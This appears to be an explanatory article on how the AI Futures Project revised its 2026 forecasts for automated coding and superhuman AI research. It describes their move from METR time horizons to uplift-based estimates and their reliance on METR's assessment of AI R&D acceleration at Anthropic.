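The AI Futures Project used to rely heavily on time horizons. Its model forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones as developers increase effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

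By August the group was looking for alternatives to horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) name two large weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the trend should be. They add two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder: company revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift because it measures the effect they want to forecast.

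The November update goes further. None of the simple extrapolations in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, uses time horizons. They forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments) | July or September 2027 |
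| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this AI will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

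The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

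If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, each doubling of the horizon can make the next one come sooner. This is a concrete reason for faster-than-exponential growth that does not depend on the claim that horizons must become infinite. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, because this implied slower growth.

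The forecast rests on evidence that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Employees' reports of their own speedup may also be too optimistic, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge.

METR's horizons for public models offer a partial check. During the baseline period of the assessment, these horizons doubled every 135 to 185 days. If progress had since become twice as fast, they should now double every 68 to 93 days. The measured doubling time of about 110 days implies a speedup of 1.2 to 1.7 times, which overlaps the lower part of METR's range but is below the central estimate. The gap may arise because Anthropic's unreleased models are improving faster than public ones, and because a trend fitted over many months responds slowly to a recent change. If the twofold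 estimate is right and the gains reach public models, their doubling time should fall below three months during 2027.
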